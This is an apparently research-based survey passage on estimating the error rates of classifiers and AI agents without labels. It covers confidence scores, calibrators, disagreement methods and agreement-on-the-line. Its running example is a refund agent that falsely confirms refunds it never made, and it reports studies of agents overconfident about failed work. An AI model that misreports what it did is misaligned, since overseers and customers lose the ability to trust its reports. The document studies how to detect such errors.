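Here are three sets of predictions for four inputs and two classes:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear-norm score |
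|---|---|---|
| Certain, two inputs in each class | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Certain, all four in one class | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 50% for each class, every time | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first two rows have the same average confidence but different nuclear norms. If the four inputs are actually split evenly between the two classes, the second classifier is wrong on half of them.

Researchers usually evaluate such scores with R², the share of the variation in accuracy across test sets that a straight-line fit explains. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 scores on image benchmarks and found an average R² of 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.891 for ATC, 0.865 for DoC and 0.863 for average confidence. The confidence-based scores tracked accuracy well for many networks but poorly for a few. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, for example, ATC had an R² of 0.41 for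 ConvNeXt, a modern network, while the nuclear norm had an R² of 0.97.

The same benchmark tested whether the scores could pick the best of several models without labels. On newly collected ImageNet photographs, ATC ranked the models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99, against 0.94 for the nuclear norm. For tumor detection on tissue slides, ATC's correlation fell to 0.11 and the nuclear norm's to 0.77. ATC is therefore sometimes the better choice, particularly when the new data closely resemble the old.

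Even when R² is high, the user has to fit a line to test sets of known accuracy to convert a confidence score into an error rate. A nuclear-norm score of 0.71, for example, does not mean 71% accuracy. Image researchers can make these test sets easily, because a blurred photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. A retailer has no equally easy way to create many sets of refund requests with known and varied failure rates, because altering a request may change what the agent should do.

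The score also assumes that the true classes are reasonably balanced. Deng, Tu and colleagues found that it became less reliable when the rarest class had fewer than 0.4 times as many examples as the most common one, while average confidence and DoC remained reliable. An agent that writes free text has no fixed set of classes. If the retailer used success and failure as its two classes, the ratio would be 1,200 to 8,800, or about 0.14, well within the range where the nuclear norm was less reliable.

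### Working with the logits

*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses the logits rather than the probabilities computed from them. The size of a logit reflects the distance between an input and the classifier's decision boundary for that class. If the boundaries run through regions with few examples, most mistakes lie near a boundary, so large distances indicate good performance. The distances are not informative when the boundaries run through crowded regions.

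MaNo, the resulting method, rescales the N × K logits to values Q between 0 and 1 and combines them into one score:

score = [(1/NK) × sum of all Q⁴]^(1/4)

The fourth power gives the most weight to confident predictions. Softmax can do the rescaling, but its exponential magnifies errors in the logits. MaNo therefore checks how far the predictions across the whole target set are from uniform. If they are close to uniform, it replaces the exponential of a logit q with the polynomial 1 + q + q²/2, which grows more slowly.

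This change helped most when the new images differed naturally from the old ones. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, MaNo's average R² was 0.89, compared with 0.61 for the nuclear norm and 0.49 for ATC. On artificially corrupted images, the nuclear norm's R² was already close to 1, so there was little room for improvement. In the 2025 benchmark, however, the nuclear norm had a higher average R² than MaNo, 0.984 compared with 0.882. The two studies used different networks and mostly different data. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that MaNo depends on the cutoff for switching between the exponential and the polynomial, which they fixed at the same value in all their experiments.

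A related method estimates how much training on the target data would change the classifier. In *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) keep the predicted label for each confident input and give each of the others a random label. They then compute the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that training on these labels would make to the classifier's last layer. A large gradient suggests poor accuracy. The method assumes that most mistakes occur at low confidence, which is not true of the refund agent, because half its failures are confident confirmations.

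### Separate thresholds and outside models

Applying a single correction to all classes can also produce misleading estimates. Classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to mistake rare classes for common ones, and seldom the reverse, so they are often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) address this in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* with MOVAL, a tool that calibrates each class separately. It can apply temperature scaling, DoC or ATC class by class and combine several confidence scores. In tests on natural and medical images, MOVAL reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on tasks that label each pixel, compared with the best earlier methods.

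Separate thresholds also allow estimates of measures other than overall accuracy, such as the share of tumors that a classifier finds. This matters when failures are rare, because a classifier that always predicts the common class can have high accuracy and still be useless. But separate thresholds would not correct the estimate for the refund agent. Suppose the retailer set one threshold for runs that end in an admission of failure and another for runs that end in a confirmation. In the older data, all 60 admissions were failures and 10 of the 940 confirmations were false. This week's estimate would be 600 failures among the admissions and about 100 among the confirmations, again 7% overall.

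All the methods so far rely on the outputs of the classifier under evaluation, or on labels that may be out of date. Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), the method that Li, Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2026, brings in a second opinion. It uses a foundation model, meaning a model with broad training that suits many tasks, in this case CLIP or SigLIP, which score how well an image matches a written description. FRAP works in four steps:

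1. Rescale the foundation model's scores so that its probabilities match the classifier's as closely as possible on the unlabeled target data.
2. For each image, average the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged probability and add up the products. The sum is high when the classifier agrees confidently with the combined prediction.
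4. Apply ATC's threshold rule to these sums instead of to the classifier's confidence.

Across 18 test settings, estimates from FRAP with CLIP were off from the true error by 6.5 points on average. COTT, which compares the distribution of the classifier's predictions with the expected distribution of labels, was nearly as accurate, at 6.7 points. ATC was off by about 8.5 points, AC by 12.3 and DoC by 12.7. FRAP gave the closest estimate in only six of the 18 settings, and on digits it was off by 12.4 points.

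Further tests examined the foundation model's contribution. Treating CLIP's own predictions as correct labels gave an average miss of 10.3 points, so the combination was better than CLIP alone. Replacing the foundation model's predictions with random probabilities gave an average miss of 8.1 points, about the same as ATC's. The choice of model and its scaling also mattered. With SigLIP, the average miss was 7.3 points using the automatic rescaling in step 1 and 5.7 using a fixed scale, the best average of all. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that FRAP's accuracy depends on how well the foundation model handles the new data, and that how to choose that model is an open question. They tested only images and leave language to future work.

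For the refund agent, an outside model would help only if it gave lower scores to the 600 false successes. A language model given only the retailer's log might rely on the same confirmations, leaving the estimate at 7%. Also giving it access to the payment processor's records could change the estimate, because the agent's confidence does not reflect the evidence in those records.

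## Confidence in a whole agent run

A classifier always has a confidence score because it computes a probability for every class, but an agent has no equivalent. Its language model does assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, but a run also contains text from other software, such as search results, database replies and error messages. Token probabilities also measure how predictable the wording was, not how likely the task was to succeed. A long tool call can be correct and still very improbable, because the model could have written it in many other ways. King and colleagues had a second model compute the probability of each agent's final action by multiplying the action's token probabilities. The results averaged roughly zero on three benchmarks where the agents succeeded in 39% to 73% of runs.

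Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes the effect of length and gives more plausible estimates, but the estimates depend heavily on which actions are used. On the problems from SWE-bench Verified, using the last action gave the 31% estimate mentioned earlier, close to the true error rate of 27%. Using the first action gave 57%, the least probable action 61%, and the average over all actions 21%.

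Many providers hide token probabilities. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that two alternatives are also impractical for most deployments, because repeating every step multiplies the cost and training a separate estimator requires labeled runs. The remaining option is to ask the agent how confident it is. Other researchers avoid the need for the agent's token probabilities by having a second model read the run.

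This research mostly tests whether a score ranks runs correctly or is calibrated, and seldom whether its average gives the right error rate. But calibration results do limit how wrong the average can be. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they group runs by confidence and average the absolute gaps between each group's average confidence and its success rate, weighted by group size. Overconfident groups offset underconfident ones in the overall average, so the estimated error rate can be off by at most the ECE. If every group is overconfident, it is off by exactly the ECE.

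### Asking the agent

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with actual success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems whose solutions change 107 lines on average. Three models attempted the tasks, and for each model, a separate agent using that same model estimated the chance of success. Before the run, this agent could read the task and the existing code but could not execute anything. During the run, it saw the work so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, either with a neutral prompt or with instructions to look for bugs first.

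| Average estimated chance of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the run, neutral review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the run, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

All but one of these averages are too high. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but its average predicted success rate after reviewing its own patches was 77%. That average implies an error rate of 23%, when the true rate was 78%.

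A reviewer with the finished patch has more information than a forecaster who has seen only the task, but the reviews ranked runs no better. AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude before the run, and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 afterwards. All three scores were lower after the run, but none of the differences is statistically significant with only 100 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT's forecasts runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the forecaster gave a browser change a 45% chance of success because it depended on an exact setting name that the agent could not look up. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and gave it 82%, but the patch failed. GPT's forecasts estimated the error rate slightly more closely than its reviews did, while the reviews were closer for Gemini and Claude.

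Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's average confidence dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. It must have matched the true success rate of 27% at some point between the last two measurements, but only someone who already knew that rate could have identified when. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found a similar weakness. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Pooling all the checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared late in runs, so the researchers recommend measuring calibration separately at each checkpoint and reporting how many runs reached it.

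Instructions to look for bugs lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 points. For GPT, confidence fell equally for good and bad patches, so subtracting a constant would have worked just as well. For Gemini and Claude, it fell more for bad patches, but the difference was again not significant. Even with these instructions, the implied error rates were 38% to 53%, while the true rates were 65% to 78%.

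Using a different model as the reviewer is not a reliable fix either. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, all four combinations of patch author and reviewer were overconfident. GPT's average confidence was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's, so the models did not consistently favor their own patches.

The problem persists in newer models. King and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, to read completed office workflows and state its confidence that the agent had succeeded. Only 39% of the runs had succeeded, and the ECE was 0.58 however finely the researchers grouped the runs. This suggests that the model was overconfident in nearly every group and that its average confidence was about 97%. An error rate estimated from that average would be about 3%, while the true rate was 61%.

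For the refund agent, small differences in stated confidence would matter a great deal. Suppose it gives its 600 admitted failures a confidence of 0 and its 9,400 confirmations an average confidence of c. The estimated error rate is then

0.06 + 0.94 × (1 − c)

This estimate equals 12% only if the agent's average confidence, c, is about 0.936, which is the share of confirmations that are true. The estimate is 7.9% if c is 0.98 and 20.1% if c is 0.85. Applying ATC's threshold to these confidence scores would not help if true and false confirmations get similar scores.

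A single number also mixes different reasons for doubt. A refund agent might be unsure because a request is complicated or because the customer has not said which order it concerns. In Matsnev's method, the agent reports two numbers at every step, its confidence in its action and its uncertainty about the request, and asks a question when its uncertainty about the request is high. On simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately vague, the method scored 73% higher than a prompt that requested one number on a combined measure of asking when necessary and not asking otherwise. The method helps an agent decide when to ask for clarification, but it does not show how often the agent's runs fail.

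### Repeating a call or borrowing another model's probabilities

Self-consistency runs a model several times on the same input and uses the share of matching answers, rather than the model's stated confidence, as the confidence score. The refund agent cannot safely repeat whole runs, because it might pay a customer twice, but it can generate a proposed tool call several times without executing it.

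In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) tested self-consistency with five samples per call. In one family of closed models, 94% to 96% of the repeated calls were identical, so there was little disagreement to measure. Self-consistency had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62 for these models, while scores based on a second model's token probabilities reached 0.72 to 0.77. When all five samples agree, self-consistency gives right and wrong calls the same score. It would be even worse as an estimate of the error rate, because an agent that always repeated itself would have an estimated error rate of zero however often it was wrong. Self-consistency worked better for a family whose outputs varied more, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81, and the second model had no clear advantage there.

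The second model in these experiments is usually a small one with openly available weights, so its token probabilities are not hidden. It reads the conversation, the tool's specification and the agent's proposed call. Zhao and colleagues compute four scores from it:

- The verdict is the probability that the second model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the call is correct.
- Teacher forcing measures the probability that it assigns to the values in the call, such as an order number or an amount.
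- Request-PMI (pointwise mutual information) is the logarithm of that probability minus the logarithm of the same probability with the customer's request removed.
- Tool-choice competition compares the chosen tool with similar alternatives.

Request-PMI corrects for values that are common regardless of the request. Suppose the second model assigns a $20 refund a probability of 0.6 with the request and 0.5 without it. The score is ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.2, so the request provides little evidence for that amount. If $48.50 has a probability of 0.3 with the request and 0.001 without it, the score is about 5.7.

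Using the probability a model assigns to its verdict can also work better than asking the model to state its confidence. When Zhao and colleagues made this change while keeping the second model the same, AUROC rose by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. On hard programming problems, a larger second model's verdict had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's own stated confidence. The advantage over the agent averaged only about 0.02 across five datasets of tool calls and app tasks.

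No score worked everywhere. On calls where the user had left out required information, the verdict was close to guessing, at 0.517. Teacher forcing can rank calls backwards when a common default value is more probable than the correct but unusual one. Combining the scores reduces these risks, but finding out which scores to reverse requires labeled examples. The experiments also tested only ranking, not whether average scores matched success rates. Request-PMI isn't a probability, so averaging it cannot give an error rate without further calibration.

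The method is least suited to tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Many failures there occur because the agent never makes a necessary call, so the second model has nothing to score. The benchmark also lacks labels for whether individual calls are correct. Scoring whole conversations gave a moderate AUROC of 0.68 on 149 runs, but Zhao and colleagues treat the benchmark as outside the method's scope. Similarly, every call in the refund agent's log may be correct even if the agent confirmed a refund without calling the payment tool.

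Combining call scores into a score for the whole run can also fail. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a difficult set of tasks from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps. Averaging a combined score over each run's steps predicted task success with an AUROC of 0.39. Using the lowest step score gave 0.47, and run length alone gave 0.61.

### How step confidences combine

If all n steps of a run must succeed, and step t does so independently with probability p_t, the run succeeds with probability

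p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

Twenty independent steps at 0.99 give 0.99²⁰, or 0.82.

If the dependence is unknown, the step probabilities determine only a range. A run cannot succeed more often than its weakest step. And the chance that at least one step fails cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances of failure. Therefore

max(0, 1 − sum of (1 − p_t)) ≤ chance of success ≤ smallest p_t

For twenty steps at 0.99, the range is 0.80 to 0.99. The upper end applies if all the failures occur in the same 1% of runs, perhaps while a payment system is down. The lower end applies if no run ever has two failed steps. At 0.95 per step, the product is 0.36 and the range is 0 to 0.95, which barely constrains the error rate.

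An exact formula replaces each p_t with q_t, the probability that step t succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. The product of these conditional probabilities is correct whatever the dependence. Lin and colleagues show how much the two kinds of probability can differ:

q_t − p_t = ρ_t × √(p_t(1 − p_t)) × √((1 − R)/R)

Here R is the chance that all earlier steps succeeded, and ρ_t is the correlation between that event and success at step t. If p_t is 0.9, R is 0.5 and ρ_t is 0.3, the difference is 0.09, so a step that succeeds 90% of the time overall would succeed 99% of the time when all earlier steps succeeded. The last factor grows as R falls, so a given correlation makes a larger difference late in a long run.

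Lin and colleagues measured this correlation in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and found it positive for both models tested. Multiplying the unconditional step success rates gave estimates that were too low after the first few steps. In a separate experiment with chains of questions, only one of four conditions showed a positive correlation, and only barely. A positive correlation makes the product too low, so if multiplying an agent's stated confidences gives an estimate that is far too high, the confidences themselves are probably inflated.

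The product rule is also inaccurate when an agent can recover from errors. Suppose each of twenty steps fails 1% of the time, independently, but the agent repairs half of these failures. The chance of success is then 0.995²⁰, or about 0.90, while the product rule gives 0.82. A run can also fail even when every step meets its own goal, for example if the agent never issues a required refund, and the product rule then overestimates the chance of success.

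One solution is to call a step successful only if the agent can still complete the task afterwards. The run then succeeds exactly when all its steps do, even if the agent has made and repaired mistakes. But an observer cannot see during the run whether a step was successful in this sense, and estimating it is as hard as the original problem.

### Scoring a run claim by claim

King and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by scoring conditions that the final result must meet, instead of the steps that led to it. Their method, Confidence Reasoning Graphs (CRGs), needs one completed run and no labels:

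1. A language model starts with the claim that the agent completed its task and divides it into conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. For a coding task, these might be that the bug is gone and that the patch has not broken anything else. The model divides and rewords the conditions until it can check each one separately.
2. It attaches evidence from particular steps of the run to each condition, marking whether the evidence supports the condition, undermines it or leaves it unverified.
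3. A separate call to a language model estimates the probability that each condition holds, given the evidence and a shortened version of the run.
4. The method multiplies these probabilities to get the confidence for the whole run.

In a successful run that enrolled an employee in health insurance, the conditions for the main objective each scored between 0.93 and 0.96. Their combined score was 0.71, and adding conditions about data integrity and company policy lowered the final score to 0.58.

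The researchers tested CRGs on programming (SWE-bench Verified), office workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym) and long tasks in which agents had written instructions to follow (SkillsBench). They also reported average confidence, so their results test the error rate directly:

| Benchmark | Runs | True error rate | CRG with Qwen-3.8 27B | CRG with GPT-5.6 Sol | Probability of final action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
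| SWE-bench Verified | 900 | 27% | 30% | 41% | 31% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 975 | 61% | 61% | 85% | 39% |
| SkillsBench | 219 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 43% |

With Qwen, the estimates were within about three points of the true error rate on all three benchmarks. The ECE for CRGs was 0.09, 0.13 and 0.11, compared with 0.18, 0.49 and 0.41 for asking Qwen directly whether the agent had succeeded. Ranking did not improve. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC was 0.57 for CRGs and 0.66 for the direct question, and on the other two benchmarks the methods were about equal.

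GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates missed by 9 to 24 points, even though its conditions followed the required logic better than Qwen's, according to three models that checked them. King and colleagues note that overlapping conditions can make the product too low by counting the same doubt twice. If the individual scores are too high, the two errors can cancel out. This may explain part of Qwen's accuracy, and it might not happen with another model or agent.

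On a separate set of office tasks, multiplying the conditions' scores gave an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.28 for taking the lowest score and 0.51 for averaging them. The researchers had used these tasks while developing their prompts, so this was not a fully independent test. But the method also worked fairly well on programming runs from two other agent systems, Codex and Claude Code, with ECEs of 0.05 and 0.11. Error-rate estimates for those systems could therefore have been off by at most 5 and 11 percentage points.

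A CRG can still be wrong if it misses evidence. In another office task, the system rejected an invalid status, and the agent corrected it and finished successfully. The graph recorded the rejection but not the correction, so the relevant condition scored 0.10 and the whole run 0.08. A person who reads the graph can find this mistake, but checking every graph would require the labor the method is supposed to save.

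The refund agent's log can't be used to verify the most important condition, that the customer received the money. The scoring prompt includes an instruction not to treat an unverified condition as false and gives 50% as a reference point for complete uncertainty. If the model scored every confirmation at 0.5, the formula for the refund agent would give an error rate of 53%. If it scored them at 0.98, the estimate would be 7.9%. The log is the same in both cases, so the difference would come from the model's prior assumptions about how reliable the confirmations are. At $0.04 to $0.07 per run, scoring the week's 10,000 runs would cost $400 to $700 either way.

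### Calibrators trained on labeled runs

A retailer with some labeled runs could train a calibrator to convert features of a run into a probability of success. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used 48 features of the agent's token probabilities. These describe how the probabilities change between steps, how much they fluctuate within a step, what they are at the beginning and end, and how long the run is. The calibrator computes a weighted sum of the features x and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

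c = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The method learns the weights w and the constant b from runs with known results. The researchers used another model to label most of the runs, after finding that it agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases they checked.

The calibrator's estimates were much better calibrated than the agents' stated confidence. With a reduced set of features, ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.07 on simple factual questions, from 0.45 to 0.10 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and from 0.66 to 0.03 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. AUROC on Humanity's Last Exam was only 0.64, so the estimates roughly matched how often the agent succeeded but did not separate successes from failures very well.

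Matching the success rate on the training data is easy because the standard way of fitting such a model chooses b so that the average prediction equals the success rate of the labeled runs. Platt scaling, which fits the same kind of curve to a single score, does much the same. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, it reduced the ECE of GPT's neutral reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, although the reviews had an AUROC of only 0.58. But anyone with labels for those runs can simply count the failures, so a calibrator helps estimate the error rate only if it remains accurate on runs without labels.

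A calibrator trained on one kind of task sometimes works on another. Zhang and colleagues trained one on simple factual questions and applied it to HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.07, slightly lower than that of a calibrator trained on HotpotQA itself. On the graduate-level science questions, the transferred calibrator's ECE was 0.30, compared with 0.10 for one trained on those questions. When they trained on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and tested on Humanity's Last Exam, ECE was 0.50, compared with 0.03 for direct training. AUROC was the same in both cases, so the transferred calibrator ranked runs as well as the directly trained one, but its probabilities were not usable for estimating the error rate.

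Simpler corrections can also improve calibration on some benchmarks and worsen it on others. King and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on their development tasks and applied it to the three test benchmarks. For CRGs with Qwen, it reduced ECE from 0.13 to 0.07 on office workflows and from 0.11 to 0.06 on SkillsBench, but increased it from 0.09 to 0.13 on SWE-bench Verified.

Training on more varied tasks may help. Zhang and colleagues trained a calibrator on seven combined datasets and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require planning and tools. It had an ECE of 0.12 without using any GAIA labels, compared with 0.14 for a calibrator trained on GAIA and 0.38 for the token probabilities of the agent's last step. An estimated error rate could still have been off by 12 points, as much as the refund agent's entire error rate. The experiments on simple factual questions used 100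 to 400 labeled runs for training. If the retailer instead labeled 400 randomly chosen runs from the current week, it could estimate a 12% error rate to within about three points without a calibrator.

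## Estimating error from disagreement between classifiers

Running two classifiers on the same inputs gives a lower limit on their average error without labels. If each input has one correct answer, at least one classifier is wrong whenever they disagree, so two classifiers that disagree on 6% of inputs have an average error of at least 3%. Disagreement gives no useful upper limit, because both classifiers may make the same mistakes on the other 94%.

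Researchers have tried three ways to estimate or bound error using disagreement. The generalization disagreement equality treats the disagreement rate between two training runs of one network as the error rate. Agreement-on-the-line uses the agreement among many models to estimate how much accuracy changes on new data. Disagreement discrepancy trains a second model to disagree with the first as much as possible on new data, which gives an upper bound on the error.

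### Two training runs of one network

Training a neural network involves chance. The initial weights and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different classifiers. Nakkiran and Bansal noticed in 2020 that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree on new inputs about as often as either of them is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result for two networks trained on the same data, which removes the need for a second labeled dataset. They call it the generalization disagreement equality (GDE):

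expected disagreement between two runs = expected error of one run

This is surprising because two networks that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they are never wrong on the same input.

The explanation that Jiang and colleagues offer is calibration, applied to a whole ensemble of training runs. Suppose there are two classes, and for some group of images a share p of all possible runs predicts the first class. Two runs drawn at random disagree if one predicts the first class and the other the second, which happens with probability

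p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If the ensemble is calibrated, the first class is correct for a share p of these images. A random run errs with probability 1 − p on those images and with probability p on the remaining share, 1 − p. The error is then p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, which equals the disagreement. This is true of every group, so it is true of the whole dataset.

Now suppose that the first class is correct for a share r of the images instead of p. The error becomes r(1 − p) + (1 − r)p, while the disagreement doesn't change. With p = 0.9:

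| How often the favored class is correct | Error of one run | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 18% |
| 90% (calibrated) | 18% | 18% |
| 70% | 34% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 18% |

Disagreement here estimates the error of a single run. In the calibrated case, a majority vote of the runs would be wrong on only 10% of the images, so disagreement would overestimate the vote's error.

Jiang and colleagues also proved a bound for ensembles that are only roughly calibrated. The gap between expected disagreement and expected error cannot exceed the class-aggregated calibration error, which compares the share of runs voting for a class with how often that class is correct, and adds up the differences over all levels of support. They measured all three quantities on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 100 networks for each source of randomness and 10,000 training images:

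| What differed between runs | Error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.04 |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.10 |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.10 |

The disagreement between the two networks was within about three percentage points of the error, but it underestimated the error when both were trained on the same data. Across the wider experiments, the error of such pairs was up to about 1.3 times their disagreement. Disagreement also roughly matched error under many changes of image style, such as from paintings to cartoons, but it failed to do so in three cases with pretrained networks, including the change from photographs to sketches.

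The theory doesn't fully explain these results. It concerns averages over many training runs, but a single pair of classifiers was usually enough to estimate the error, even though an ensemble of two is badly calibrated. The theory also doesn't predict when an ensemble will be calibrated. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, which could be used to count the errors directly.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) raise this circularity as their main objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. Jiang and colleagues added it to their own caveats after reading a draft. Kirsch and Gal also found a much shorter proof, which shows that expected disagreement is the error rate predicted from the ensemble's own probabilities. The method therefore depends on calibration, just as average confidence does.

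Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration can be taken for granted by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on that dataset and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same classes from another source. They began with the images on which the networks agreed most and gradually included more disputed ones. On both datasets, calibration got worse as disagreement rose, which is where an estimate of the error matters most. It was also worse overall on CINIC-10. However, the gap between error and disagreement leveled off, so the match between the two that Jiang and colleagues observed was more robust than the calibration they used to explain it.

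The equality also holds for two random samples from one calibrated model, so a retailer could in principle run its refund agent twice on each request. Suppose it replays the week's 10,000 requests in a sandbox where no money moves, and compares whether each run ends with a confirmation. The original runs and the replays each contain 600 admitted failures, 300 of them on the same requests. The two sets then disagree on 600 requests, so the estimated error rate is 6%, half the true rate. The 600 false successes add no disagreements if the agent confirms those refunds both times.

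For open-ended outputs, the retailer would need a rule for deciding when two results are the same. Two software patches can differ in every line and both fix the bug, and two research summaries can make the same mistake in different words. The retailer could compare the final state of a database after each run, if only one final state is correct. It would also need current labels to show that a result reached in 90% of repeated runs is right 90% of the time.

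### Agreement among many models

A retailer with labels from an earlier period knows the old error rate and needs only to estimate how much it has changed. Earlier research found that, for many kinds of distribution shift, plotting models' accuracies on new data against their accuracies on old data gives points close to a straight line. The retailer could use this line to predict a model's new accuracy from its old one, but fitting the line requires labels for the new data.

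*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to find the line without those labels. The researchers measured how often pairs of neural networks agreed on the old data and on the new data. When the accuracies fell on a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. Unlike the GDE, this finding does not require agreement to equal accuracy.

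The lines are straight only after a probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into the corresponding position on a standard normal curve. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With slope a and intercept b,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b

The simpler of the two methods built on this, ALine-S, has four steps:

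1. Measure each model's accuracy on the labeled old data.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the old data and on the unlabeled new data.
3. Fit a line to the transformed agreements to obtain a and b.
4. Apply the same line to each model's old accuracy.

Suppose three models agree as follows:

| Pair | Agreement on old data | Agreement on new data |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 83% |
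| A and C | 85% | 77% |
| B and C | 80% | 71% |

The fitted line has a slope of about 0.91 and an intercept of about −0.21. If model A was right on 92% of the old data, its transformed accuracy there is 1.41. The predicted value on the new data is 0.91 × 1.41 − 0.21, or 1.07, which corresponds to an accuracy of 86%. Model A's estimated error on the new data is 14%, up from 8% on the old data.

ALine-S uses the new agreements only to fit the line. The second method, ALine-D, also uses each pair's distance from the line. If a pair agrees on the new data more often than the line predicts, ALine-D assumes that the two models' average accuracy is also higher than the line predicts, by the same amount on the transformed scale. Each pair gives one equation whose unknowns are the two models' accuracies on the new data, and least squares finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations. This requires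 at least three models.

Both methods include a check that needs no new labels. If the agreements lie close to a line, the accuracies probably do too, and if the agreements are scattered, the estimates are unreliable. On satellite images, agreement had an R² of 0.995, and the slopes were 0.954 for agreement and 0.952 for accuracy. On tissue slides from different hospitals, the R² was only 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy.

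Baek and colleagues tested the methods on at least 150 networks for most datasets and 50 for ImageNet. This table shows how far the estimates were off on average, in percentage points, for some of the tests. The last column gives the results of using the disagreement rate as the estimate of the error rate, based on the GDE.

| New data | R² of agreement | ALine-D | ATC | Disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
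| CIFAR-10 photographs, newly collected | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet photographs, newly collected | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.42 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Tissue slides | 0.23 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

ALine-D was accurate wherever the check passed, and it was more accurate than ATC even where the check failed. Its advantage was greatest for weak models, whose accuracy ATC tended to estimate poorly. It also worked with snapshots saved during a single training run instead of separate models. In that case, its estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on the new CIFAR-10 photographs and 3.6 on the new ImageNet ones. But nobody had a theory of why the lines should match, and they did not match for older kinds of classifier, such as random forests.

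These networks had learned their tasks from scratch. Most language-model applications start from a foundation model, which developers may then fine-tune briefly for a task. Copies of one foundation model could remain so similar that they keep agreeing on new data even when their accuracy falls. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this on image and language models. When the copies were trained on the same data in different orders, or on different subsets of it, they often agreed almost as much on new data as on old data, so the agreement line did not match the accuracy line. Starting each copy with a different random final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into an answer, usually made the lines match.

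The method used to make the models differ had a large effect on the estimates. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D's estimates were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers, 37% with shuffled data and 36% with different subsets. Combining different language models, such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, also worked. For models trained to answer questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on questions about Amazon reviews, ALine-D's estimates were off by 3.6% of the true score and ATC's by 24%.

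The researchers relied on the method only when R² was above 0.95. On ImageNet photographs with one type of artificial noise, agreement had an R² of 0.89, which looks like a good fit, but ALine-D's estimates were off by 50%, compared with 13% for ATC. Agreement was also unreliable for models used without fine-tuning, which is how many companies use commercial language models.

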